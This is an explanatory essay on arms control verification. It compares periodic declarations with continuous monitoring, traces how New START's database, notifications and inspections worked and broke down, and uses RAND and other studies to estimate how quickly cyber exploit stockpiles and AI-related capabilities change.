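# Periodic declarations and continuous monitoring for fast-changing military capabilities, from New START to cyber and AI

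## What is the difference between counting a stock and monitoring a flow?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that rival states hold, build, test or use, and verification means checking whether those states comply. Under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, much of that work consisted of counting. Each government declared how many missiles, launchers and bombers it had, and the other checked the figures. New START, the US-Russian treaty that entered into force in February 2011, relied on such counts. They suit weapons that take years to build and stay in service for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and tools for breaking into computer networks change much faster. Governments that wanted to limit them would have to decide whether to count the items or watch the process that produces them.

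A stock is the number of items a state holds at one moment. A flow is the rate at which a state makes, uses, moves or loses items. Production capacity is the most a state could make in a period with the plant, people and materials it has.

A bathtub illustrates the difference between a stock, a flow and a capacity. Water enters through the tap and leaves through the drain, and the Donella Meadows Project's *Systems Thinking Resources* explains that these two flows together determine the level. The level at noon is the stock, and the litres per minute through the tap and drain are the flows. Capacity is the rate at which the tap would deliver water if fully open, which can't be worked out from the water level. The level can also stay the same while a lot of water moves through the tub. If the tap and drain are both shut, the level is the same at noon and at one o'clock. It is also the same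 if ten litres enter and ten leave every minute, although 600 litres have passed through the tub in that hour.

A military example is the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor that the US Army fires from its Patriot air defence system at incoming missiles and aircraft. *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production* (Defense News, 2026) reported that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had agreed to raise yearly production from 600 to 2,000. Suppose a government declares its interceptors every six months, reports 1,000 of them and fires none. If it receives 600 a year, it will have 300 more than it declared by the time the next declaration is due. At 2,000 a year it will have 1,000 more, which doubles its stock. A war would push the error the other way, because the declaration would still count missiles the government had fired.

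Capacity is harder to establish than either stock or flow. The US Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization*, which estimates capacity for American industry, defines it as "the greatest level of output a plant can maintain" on a realistic work schedule and with enough inputs. American manufacturers used 78.2% of their capacity on average between 1972 and 2024 and went above 90% only in wartime. Measuring a typical factory's output would therefore underestimate what it could make in an emergency by about a fifth, though an average across all manufacturing is a poor guide to any one missile plant.

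Announcements can mislead in the other direction. *Lockheed Martin to triple PAC-3 MSE missile output* (Singsit, 2026) gives 2030 as the date for the tripled capacity. L3Harris, which makes the rocket motors, broke ground on two new plants only in June 2026. According to UNN's *Boeing to triple production of guidance heads for Patriot missiles*, industry representatives warned that Congress had not yet allocated money for the production agreements. The figure of 2,000 missiles a year is still a plan, and a rival who wanted to know actual output would have to look at motors, guidance parts and budgets as well as the final assembly line.

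### Four ways of checking

A declaration is a state's own list of what it has and where. In a snapshot declaration, a state reports its stocks as of a fixed date, and it repeats the report at set intervals. A state sends a notification when it makes, moves, converts or destroys a declared item. Declarations record stocks and notifications record flows, and the nuclear treaties already contained some of both.

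On-site inspections put foreign observers on the monitored state's territory. *Verification and implementation*, an online teaching unit on arms control, distinguishes routine inspections, which are scheduled, from challenge inspections, which are prompted by suspicion. Inspectors mostly confirm what their governments already believe. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes inspections under the 1991 START treaty as a way to confirm satellite data and the other side's declarations, not as an independent source of information. In a few cases states have gone further and accepted continuous monitoring, which is uninterrupted observation by resident inspectors, cameras, seals, sensors or logs.

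National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it can use without anyone's permission. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on these sensors first and added data exchanges and inspections later, according to the UN disarmament research institute's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019). Both countries would run the satellites for ordinary intelligence even without a treaty. But satellites miss a good deal. Before START, according to the Congressional Research Service, American analysts could only estimate how many missiles were leaving Soviet factories, because satellites could not watch the sites all the time and the traffic was hard to tell apart.

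The tools work best together. Under New START, each long-range missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, so an inspector could check whether a missile belonged at a base by reading its number, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. Such checks help little with sites the state never declared. International inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited information to find secret nuclear facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

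Checking also has to reveal a violation early enough for the other side to respond. Breakout time is how long a state needs to gain a militarily significant advantage once it starts to cheat, and detection time is how long the violation goes undiscovered. No treaty is fully verifiable, according to the Congressional Research Service, and since the 1970s American officials have asked whether they would detect a militarily significant violation soon enough to respond and offset the threat. To do so, detection time plus response time must be shorter than breakout time. If breakout takes a year and a rival needs four months to respond, the rival has eight months to detect the violation and must check often enough to do so. If breakout takes three months, the same rival can't respond in time even if it detects the violation instantly.

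### Why states refuse inspectors

States regularly refuse closer monitoring, even though it would seem to be the answer. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they were also an opportunity for espionage (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides disagreed about other things as well, and the treaty they eventually agreed on still allowed underground tests.

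The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a general theory on this difficulty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set up a game between a state B that might arm and a state A that watches it. In each period B can secretly invest in a weapon at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability λ, in which case everybody finds out. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. B has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

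δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the total value that the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict, which is also the most that A can offer B for compliance. *G* is how much better off B is if it becomes armed than if A catches and punishes it, and δ, a number below one, discounts the future. The left side is the reward that B puts at risk, multiplied by the chance that A detects the cheating. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the more quickly and reliably B can arm, the more closely A has to watch, which is why their theory is relevant to fast-changing weapons.

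The game assumes that if B succeeds, it reveals its new weapon because doing so gives it bargaining power. That assumption fits a missile, but it may not fit a hidden route into a foreign network, since the victim can close a route it knows about.

If monitoring had no downside for B, the two states could always find a level of it that supported a deal. Coe and Vaynman conclude that such a deal would survive even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly, because A would see the cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. This seems to conflict with the American standard of detecting violations in time to respond. I think the two are compatible only if A maintains its defences. If A reduced them because of the agreement, it would need the warning time.

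Openness puts B at risk, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how somebody might attack the base. B must be open enough for A to trust it, but not so open that A would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible. A needs more openness to trust B when the banned items are small, resemble civilian goods, and can be made quickly at many sites. If those sites also hold other secrets, B can reveal less before A would rather exploit the knowledge.

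Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspections, since spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build, usually in the open. They reached no agreement on aircraft. Factories could switch from civil to military planes, and the historian Richard Overy, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, explains that photographs allowed estimates of an enemy's air strength but gave little idea of its reserves or its potential for wartime mobilisation. Governments could therefore estimate the stock but not the capacity. Inspectors could have examined that capacity, as Allied inspectors had in Germany after the First World War, but in 1932 the British Admiralty feared that they would discover how far Britain's own war stocks had dwindled.

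In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it had something to hide.

States can sometimes ease the conflict between verification and secrecy by measuring less. In the talks on the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections anywhere at any time. They instead proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles.

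How much this explains the rarity of arms control is debatable. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how often fear of exposure prevented a deal. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks can block a deal only because sufficiently intrusive monitoring is usually dangerous. Vaynman's later book gives politics a larger role. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible.

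### Exploits and AI models

Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar impact, because warships are large objects that nobody mistakes for civilian goods. A cyber inventory consists of vulnerabilities (flaws in a system), exploits (code that uses a flaw to make the system do what its owner does not intend), implants (software an intruder leaves inside a system for later use), and accesses (working ways into particular foreign networks). A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. According to Lin's *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, an attacker can often use a given cyber weapon only once, because the attack usually reveals the flaw and the victim can then repair it.

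Developers make an AI model in a training run, in which many specialised chips process data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Both use compute, the processing done by the chips, which engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). The chips are a stock and the compute they supply is a flow, while the weights are a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

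Daley considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. He thinks compute is moderately easy to observe, since data centres and their power sources are visible and an agreement could require operators to produce logs. He also expects Coe and Vaynman's problem to apply here, because each further step to assure the other side of compliance may expose something of strategic value.

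When the Congressional Research Service described New START in 2011, Russia was adding six or seven long-range missiles a year to its force, whereas the Soviet Union had produced dozens a year in the 1980s. At that rate, new production would make a six-month-old count wrong by three or four missiles. Turnover, the share of a stock that a state loses or replaces between two declarations, was low enough that the old count remained a good guide to the new one. That may not hold for exploits, or for AI systems whose capabilities grow between reports. A report on these may be accurate on its date but no longer useful by the time the next one arrives.

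## How did New START keep a six-monthly count accurate?

New START's twice-yearly count would have gone out of date between reports if the two governments had exchanged nothing else. Russia declared 1,512 deployed warheads on 1 March 2014 and 1,643 on 1 September, a rise of about 9%, according to the chronology in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. In 2017 its total fell by about 12% within one reporting period, from 1,765 to 1,561. Russia was adding only a few new missiles a year, so most of the change probably came from missiles and submarines going in and out of service, and from crews loading more or fewer warheads on each missile.

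To keep the count accurate between declarations, each government notified the other when a declared weapon moved or changed status, and each could send inspectors to check the declarations against the weapons. The notifications and inspections broke down between 2020 and 2023, and later American assessments give some idea of what they had contributed.

### What the two governments counted

From February 2018, New START limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and a total of 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. A missile counted as deployed if it sat in an operational launcher, which could be an underground silo, a truck or a tube on a submarine.

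The 800 limit was meant to make breakout harder, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty did not limit spare missiles, but they are of little use without launchers. The treaty also banned systems for rapidly reloading launchers.

The U.S. State Department's *The New START Treaty*, a set of slides from 2012, gives the totals that the two governments declared for March of that year:

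| | Limit from February 2018 | United States, March 2012 | Russia, March 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 812 | 494 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,737 | 1,492 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,040 | 881 |

Russia was under two of the treaty's limits six years before the deadline. It had about 200 fewer deployed missiles and bombers than allowed, so it had little reason to hide extra ones.

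The totals came from a database of the number, type, location and technical characteristics of every weapon the treaty covered. Every six months each government sent the other a complete update, due within 30 days of the end of the period, so the figures could be a month old when they arrived. For warheads, each side gave its overall total, the totals on land-based and on submarine-launched missiles, and the number at each missile or submarine base, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024.

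Under the 1991 START treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), the two sides counted launchers and multiplied by a number of warheads agreed for each type of missile. Anyone who could count silos from space could therefore check most of the total. New START instead counted the actual warheads on each missile, which could be fewer than the maximum and could change from month to month. This made the count more realistic but harder to check.

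The 2002 Moscow Treaty came closest to a pure snapshot. It limited deployed warheads without defining them or specifying how to count them, and the two governments had to report their totals only once, on 31 December 2012. New START replaced it before that date.

### Following one missile through a move

The unique identifier on each missile and heavy bomber was usually its factory serial number. START had recorded such numbers only for mobile land-based missiles. The *New START annex inspections* also required each government to repeat a deployed missile's number on or near its launcher, where inspectors could read it.

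Suppose Russia takes a missile off its launcher truck at one base, sends it to a repair site and later deploys it at another base. The U.S. Department of Defense has published the form for reporting such changes. The sender entered the type of missile, the name and coordinates of the place, and the missile's identifier, listed as either "deployed" or "non-deployed". The sender also gave the change in the number of items, the new total and the date. Each message had a running number for the year and a space for the numbers of earlier messages about related events. The recipient could detect a lost message from a gap in the numbering, and an error in the count from a new total that did not follow from the old one.

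When the missile comes off its truck, Russia reports its identifier as non-deployed and lowers the first base's total of deployed missiles by one. The missile may spend no more than 30 days in transit and may go only to certain kinds of declared site, such as storage, repair and test facilities. When it arrives, Russia adds its identifier to the repair site's entry. Once a crew loads the missile onto a launcher at the second base, Russia reports it as deployed again and raises that base's total by one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* says this combination of identifiers and movement notices helped inspectors make sure they could count every missile and bomber.

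If Russia reported that the missile had gone for repair but left it on its truck, American inspectors could find its identifier at the first base or find the missile missing from the repair site. If Russia moved the missile without sending a message, its identifier would be at the second base without a matching entry in the database. Satellites could also expose a false entry without an inspection, because keeping a spare missile at an undeclared site, or at a different site from the one in the database, was itself a violation. But none of these checks would detect a missile at a secret site that the satellites had missed.

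A false number of warheads was harder to expose, because satellites can't see inside a missile's nose cone. The two sides relied on Type One inspections, which took place at bases with deployed weapons. Each side could make ten a year. When the inspectors arrived, the host told them how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that each hold one warhead. The host therefore had to give a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would check.

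The host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, as long as each had its own cover and the inspectors could still count them. This limited the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors learn more than they came to check.

Ten counts a year is a small sample. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads and inspectors chose at random from the whole force, they would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one in a year. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10%. Large-scale cheating would therefore have been risky, but a government that added a few warheads would probably have gone undetected for a year or more. In practice, inspectors chose one missile at one base at a time and could use intelligence to pick the base, so their odds may have been somewhat better.

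Type Two inspections covered sites that held only non-deployed weapons, and each side could conduct up to eight a year. Inspectors used them to check spare missiles and launchers, to confirm that the other side had destroyed weapons properly, and to revisit sites it had stopped using. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year in total, compared with 28 under START. The Congressional Research Service considers the two totals roughly equivalent because one Type One inspection combined two tasks that START had kept separate.

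### What happened between the reports

New START required 43 types of notification, by the State Department's count. Each government had to tell the other when it planned to launch a missile and when one of its heavy bombers left its home country for more than 24 hours. It had to report when it intended to convert or destroy a weapon, when it started, and when it finished. It also had to announce the first prototype of a new missile type. START had placed resident inspectors at missile factories, but New START instead required notice 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory.

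By 17 May 2012 the two governments had exchanged over 2,300 notifications, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). That is about five a day over the treaty's first 15 months. Not all concerned weapons, since the standard forms also covered details such as inspectors' names and the flight plans of their aircraft. In 2011 each side carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed, and each had made five more by mid-May 2012.

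Under New START, each notice of a move or a change of status updated the database between the six-monthly declarations. The State Department called this combination of database and notifications a "living document". Every six months, both sides could compare the running record with a fresh total. If the figures differed, either side could ask for an explanation or raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body that was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

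Notifications showed changes in missiles more directly than changes in warheads. When a missile went into storage, or a submarine into long-term maintenance, its warheads left the deployed total, so the other side could estimate the change. But if technicians added a warhead to a missile in its silo, the missile's deployment status would not change. The other side would learn of the addition only from the next six-monthly declaration, or if inspectors happened to choose that missile.

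The two governments also exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. The treaty allowed exchanges on up to five launches per side each year, but in practice they exchanged data on only one. The first exchange, on 6 April 2012, concerned a launch in 2011. Neither side needed this data to check any of the three limits, and it mainly gave each side some insight into the other's missiles. START had required much more telemetry because that treaty restricted missile development.

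### Why the method suited missiles

Each side's deployed force consisted of a few hundred large objects, and each could carry a number for its whole working life. They could stay only at declared sites, and getting rid of them left evidence. A government could remove a silo from the count by digging it out to a depth of eight metres, blowing it up to a depth of six, or filling it with rubble and gravel. To reuse a mobile launcher's chassis for another purpose, it had to repaint the parts visible to satellites.

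Because forces changed slowly, inspectors could also miss something for a while without much harm. In 2024 the United States eliminated six land-based missiles and the first stages of eight submarine-launched ones, out of a force of several hundred. Russia was building so few missiles that, on some estimates, it would struggle to keep even the 700 it was allowed.

New START also benefited from the closer monitoring under START. During that treaty's 15 years, American officials had counted Russian mobile missiles as they entered and left the force. By 2010 they had something close to continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from which they could infer the current stock. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was one reason the United States accepted looser rules on mobile missiles. Two governments without such a record could not rely as confidently on 18 inspections a year,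 because they would first have to establish that the opening declaration was complete.

Even an accurate count could differ from what the weapons could carry. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although the Arms Control Association puts the maximum load at 16 to 20. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none, and negotiators settled on one as an arbitrary figure. In 2010 the Obama administration planned to keep up to 60 nuclear bombers, which would have counted as 60 warheads but could have carried roughly 960 to 1,200. The treaty did not limit the bombs and cruise missiles stored for bombers.

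START had used a different set of arbitrary numbers. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, a Soviet one as eight, and a bomber without such missiles as one. The same aircraft could therefore count differently under each treaty even though its capabilities were the same. The gap between counted and real loads did little damage, probably because both governments knew the rule and could estimate the real loads themselves. It would have mattered more if they had disagreed about how much a bomber could carry.

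The treaty's definitions also caused disputes. It defined a mobile launcher as one mounted on a self-propelled vehicle. Because railway cars are pulled by a locomotive, critics in 2010 asked whether Russia could escape the limits by putting missiles on them. Others answered that the treaty's general definition of a launcher would cover a railway car anyway. The question was not urgent, since Russia had closed its last base for missile trains in 2007.

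Either government could raise a new kind of strategic weapon in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, but the other did not have to accept that the treaty covered it. During ratification, American officials planned to argue that the treaty did not cover some future long-range conventional weapons. A commission that meets twice a year can probably keep up with weapons that take a decade to develop. If weapons change faster, much of a state's arsenal could fall outside the agreed definitions before the two sides decide whether to count it.

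### After the exchanges stopped

In March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, an anonymous Russian defence official threatened to halt the inspections, but Russia did not do so. The inspections were still the first part of the system to stop, when both governments suspended them in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Notifications and data updates continued, including after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

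On 8 August 2022 Russia announced that it would not allow inspections to resume. It argued that American travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, giving the Americans a one-sided advantage. The two governments planned to discuss the matter in Cairo from 29 November, but Russia postponed the meeting the day before, and neither side gave a reason.

The rest of the system collapsed within a few months. On 31 January 2023 the State Department announced that Russia was not complying with the treaty. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would suspend its participation, citing Western hostility, and the foreign ministry accused the United States of breaking the treaty's numerical limits. Washington called the accusation baseless and the suspension legally invalid. Russia sent formal notice on 28 February and stopped sending all treaty data and notifications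 that day, but it promised to stay within the limits and to keep announcing missile test launches.

Washington responded by withholding its own data update for 1 March 2023 and, from 1 June, its notifications about missiles and launchers. It also stopped sharing telemetry and suspended Russian inspections in the United States. These steps denied Russia the same kinds of information that Russia had withheld, but they did not restore American access to Russian data.

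Because Russia never sent its update for March 2023, its last complete declaration described its forces on 1 September 2022. By the end of 2024 that declaration was 28 months old. The State Department's report on 2024 lists what Washington had lost with each input:

- Without the six-monthly updates it had no treaty baseline for the number of deployed warheads.
- Without Type One inspections it no longer received the warhead number for each missile at a base, and it could not check up to ten missiles a year in person. Russia also no longer ran the risk that inspectors would catch a false number.
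- Without notifications it lost a main source of information on weapons that Russia had destroyed or converted, as well as the changes in deployment status that hinted at changes in warheads.

The State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It therefore could not certify that Russia had complied, and called this a serious concern. It did not conclude that the violations it had found threatened American national security.

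This was a mixed result for the American standard of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Washington could still do most of what that standard required without Russia's help, at least for a couple of years and against a force that grew slowly. The unclassified text does not give the evidence behind the high confidence, but a classified annex has more detail. Much of that confidence probably comes from satellites and the long record of Russian missiles, because a large build-up would involve launchers, submarines or bases that analysts already watched.

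Washington lost the exact warhead count. Russia's declared total had moved by more than 100 warheads within six months in 2014 and again in 2017, so a force just under the limit could cross it without any new missiles. The State Department considered renewed inspections, updates and notifications "uniquely valuable" for checking the number, but acknowledged that they would not have removed all uncertainty about it. That seems right given how few missiles inspectors could open, and it suggests that Washington had always relied heavily on Russia's declarations for the exact number.

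On 22 September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty ended. This would have kept the limits without the means to check compliance. The United States did not respond, according to an Arms Control Association account last reviewed in April 2026, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It had been the only nuclear arms control agreement in force between the two countries since the United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Until it expired, the State Department could maintain that Russia was breaking the law by withholding data. Neither government now owes the other a database, notifications or inspections under the treaty.

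## How quickly does a cyber inventory change?

New START's half-yearly count worked partly because neither country could add or retire missiles quickly. The parts of a cyber inventory change at different speeds. Access to a particular network can vanish in a day, while a vulnerability can stay secret for years. Writers on cyber conflict often describe cyber weapons as expiring soon and needing constant replacement, but this is true of only some parts of an inventory.

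### Why a cyber weapon stops working

The political scientist Max Smeets calls cyber weapons transitory, meaning that their ability to do harm is temporary. Nuclear warheads age slowly, and when he wrote, the newest American ones were already about 25 years old. A cyber weapon depends on a flaw in software that somebody else maintains. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, and the weapon then fails against every user who installs it. Many users delay because they first have to test that the patch doesn't break their other programs, so the weapon tends to lose its targets over weeks or months.

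According to Smeets, how quickly a cyber weapon declines depends on the type of flaw, how the attacker reaches it, the payload (the code that does the damage), and who the attacker and defender are. The owner has to keep paying for replacements, so a cyber programme needs a different kind of budget from a conventional weapons programme. Smeets thinks this favours great powers. Some strategists expect owners to strike before a weapon expires, while others expect them to save it for when they need it most.

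Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that a victim has to notice the attack, find the flaw behind it, take the weapon apart to learn its signatures, and then write and install a patch. Until the victim has done all this, the attacker may be able to use the weapon again, so the claim that a cyber weapon works only once is too strong.

### How long flaws stay secret

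Public research on zero-days is sparse, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017). The best-known data come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group of vulnerability researchers, which they called BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products.

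For each exploit, three analysts looked for the dates when BUSBY found the flaw and when the exploit first worked reliably. They then searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and other public sources for signs that an outsider had found and disclosed the same flaw. If one had, they counted the exploit as dead from the date of disclosure.

Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial. They had suitable records for 127 exploits. The median flaw became public after 5.07 years. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The average life was 6.9 years, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. The average is less reliable than the median because they had to assume how long the surviving flaws would last after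 the data ended.

If flaws become public at a constant rate, these lifetimes imply that a state would lose about 7% of its zero-days in six months. A stock of newly found flaws would lose about 9%, because the risk of becoming public was highest in the early years. Russia's declared warhead total changed by about as much between its two reports in 2014. Although that was only a net change, the comparison suggests that, on RAND's figures, a stock of zero-days does not obviously change too fast for a six-monthly declaration.

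Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often outsiders found a flaw that BUSBY already held. The median was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days, and the rate over the full 14 years was 40%. An average life of 6.9 years would imply a higher yearly loss of about 13%. The two estimates probably differ because one is a median over many years and the other comes from a smaller set of exploits. Under both estimates, most of the stock would survive a year.

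These figures matter to governments deciding whether to keep a flaw or tell the software's maker about it, a choice the United States makes through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). If flaws last long enough and outsiders rarely find them, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose one, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Disclosure would then remove few flaws from the stock.

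### Why other estimates are shorter

BUSBY may not be typical, because it was a skilled group that wanted the flaws it exploited to stay secret. It also left 20 to 30 operationally sensitive exploits out of the data. Ablon and Bogart had no records from a rival state, so they used public discoveries as a stand-in for what an adversary might find, which they called a weak assumption.

Ablon and Bogart's survival analysis also excludes 21 of the 207 exploits, which failed because the software's maker rewrote the code and removed the flaw without knowing it was there. The researchers they interviewed thought that code changes ended more of their exploits than rediscovery did. The 6.9-year figure therefore probably overstates how long an exploit works against up-to-date software, although the exploit may still work against older versions.

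Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied public reports of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated that at least two people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year. That is about three times RAND's rate. The difference may be real, because many people search popular software for rewards using similar tools, while BUSBY may have searched different software with different methods. A state's stockpile could resemble either group, depending on how the state finds vulnerabilities.

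A later RAND study for the US Marine Corps, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, found much shorter lifespans for vulnerabilities in some products. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues collected 233 publicly known vulnerabilities, most of which attackers had exploited. Few records show when a flaw first entered the software, so they measured from the last major update before its discovery to the release of a patch. The last column below is calculated from their medians and the median in RAND's earlier study, assuming a constant rate of loss.

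| Where the flaw is | Flaws in the sample | Median life in days | Share lost in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's exploits, all products | 127 | about 1,850 | 7% |
| Home routers and similar devices | 8 | 1,169 | 10% |
| Business networks and email servers | 10 | 510 | 22% |
| Industrial control systems | 8 | 167 | 53% |
| Mobile phones | 20 | 91 | 75% |
| Desktop software and browsers | 98 | 63 | 86% |

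On the Marine Corps figures, if a state declared 100 zero-days in desktop software, about 86 would be useless by the next half-yearly report, compared with seven on the BUSBY figures. Neither number is a good estimate alone. Tierney and colleagues mostly studied flaws that attackers had used and defenders had caught, which biases their estimate towards short lifespans. Their starting date also understates the age of flaws that had survived earlier updates. BUSBY's records include flaws that nobody else had found, which biases its estimate towards long lifespans. The turnover of a working government stock probably falls between the two and would depend heavily on the products the stock targets.

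It is unclear whether a government could predict which of the flaws it holds will last. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe flaws in the BUSBY data did not become public sooner than minor ones, and that flaws in widely available programs did not become public sooner than others. Ablon and Bogart found no significant difference between operating systems, but they had too few cases to rule one out. Tierney and colleagues found that flaws in network equipment lasted significantly longer than most others, though they had only 18 examples.

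The BUSBY data end in March 2016. AI tools for finding software flaws have improved greatly since then. If many teams now use similar tools on the same code, rediscovery could be faster and lifetimes shorter than RAND estimated.

### Why public counts do not measure holdings

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, also keeps a public list of those that attackers have used. Tierney and colleagues drew 171 of their 233 cases from it, covering 2014 to August 2022. But a flaw appears on the list only after someone uses it, a defender notices, and the discovery becomes public. BUSBY alone had more than 200 exploits in its records, and outsiders had not disclosed most of the flaws behind them.

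The yearly total of zero-days reported as exploited can rise because attackers used more of them, defenders caught more, or companies became more willing to report them. The total is weak evidence of how many any state holds, since a government that built up hundreds of exploits and never used them would add nothing to it.

### How quickly a state can make replacements

Researchers usually spend more effort finding a usable flaw than exploiting it. After finding a flaw they thought worth exploiting, BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to write a fully working exploit. They finished almost a third within a week and 71% within a month, although one took 955 days. Only 10% took longer than 90 days, so a state with enough skilled staff could turn most of the unexploited flaws it holds into exploits between two half-yearly reports. A count of finished exploits would not include those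 flaws.

The stock can also grow without any new discoveries. A flaw that nobody can exploit today may become exploitable when a later version of the software removes the obstacle. Some developers keep lists of such flaws and check them again after each release, because this takes less work than searching for new ones.

A government can use exploits it does not hold. According to Ablon and Bogart, some buyers limit how many vulnerabilities they keep for each system, so they may pay a developer to hold an exploit for later purchase or rental. Other buyers lease exploits, typically for about two years. One development group estimated that half its exploits stayed in its own stock, while another said that 99% went to customers. An accurate list of a government's own exploits could therefore omit a large reserve that it could buy at short notice.

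Tierney and colleagues simulated steady replacement, with the Marine Corps buying 20 capabilities a year for five years, of which 75% were exploits, 15% implants and 10% payloads. The aim was to have at least five working at all times. Buying 100 in total was enough in most scenarios, at an estimated cost of $125 million to $375 million. When they assumed that each capability lasted only as long as the gap between minor software updates, the Marines needed 200, and the cost reached about $625 million in the most expensive case.

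On these assumptions, a force could need 100 or 200 purchases to keep a handful of weapons in service, so a count on any one day would reveal little about the size of the programme. But the scenarios are illustrations, with lifetimes and buying schedules chosen in advance and prices taken from a broker's published offers for zero-days. The simulation estimates how much short lifetimes would cost and does not measure how often the Marines replace their weapons.

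### Why accesses are different

Implants are hard to maintain, and Ablon and Bogart heard one estimate that put the price of one implant at $1 million. An access is narrower than an exploit or an implant because it works for only one network. A state can use the same exploit against thousands of computers that run the same software, but it can't transfer an access from one power company to another.

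Access to a target takes time to gain but can be lost quickly. According to an article from the think tank CIRSD, an attacker who has not already broken in cannot launch a sophisticated attack within hours or even days, except against the worst-defended targets. After a break-in, time is on the defender's side, according to *The 4th in the 5th*, a blog post from Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on hackers. The defender needs to find only one trace of the intruder, such as a suspicious file or an unexpected connection, and can then uncover the rest of the operation.

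This may exaggerate how fragile accesses are. An attacker usually controls implants through outside servers, and *Cyber Warfare*, a paper on this infrastructure, argues that an owner can use it to update a weapon's parts even after placing them in a target's system. Some operators have also stayed hidden for years. When the security company Kaspersky exposed the Equation Group in 2015, these hackers, who had apparent links to the US National Security Agency (NSA), had escaped notice for 14 years. But the group may have lost and replaced many individual accesses during that time.

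Because accesses are slow to gain and quick to lose, a state could accurately report an access in the morning, lose it by evening, and be unable to restore it before the next report. A reporting interval suited to vulnerabilities would miss many of these changes.

### Losing many items at once

Average lifetimes can also mislead because a state may lose many items at once. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used four zero-days in Microsoft software. Researchers who analysed the worm in 2010 exposed all four.

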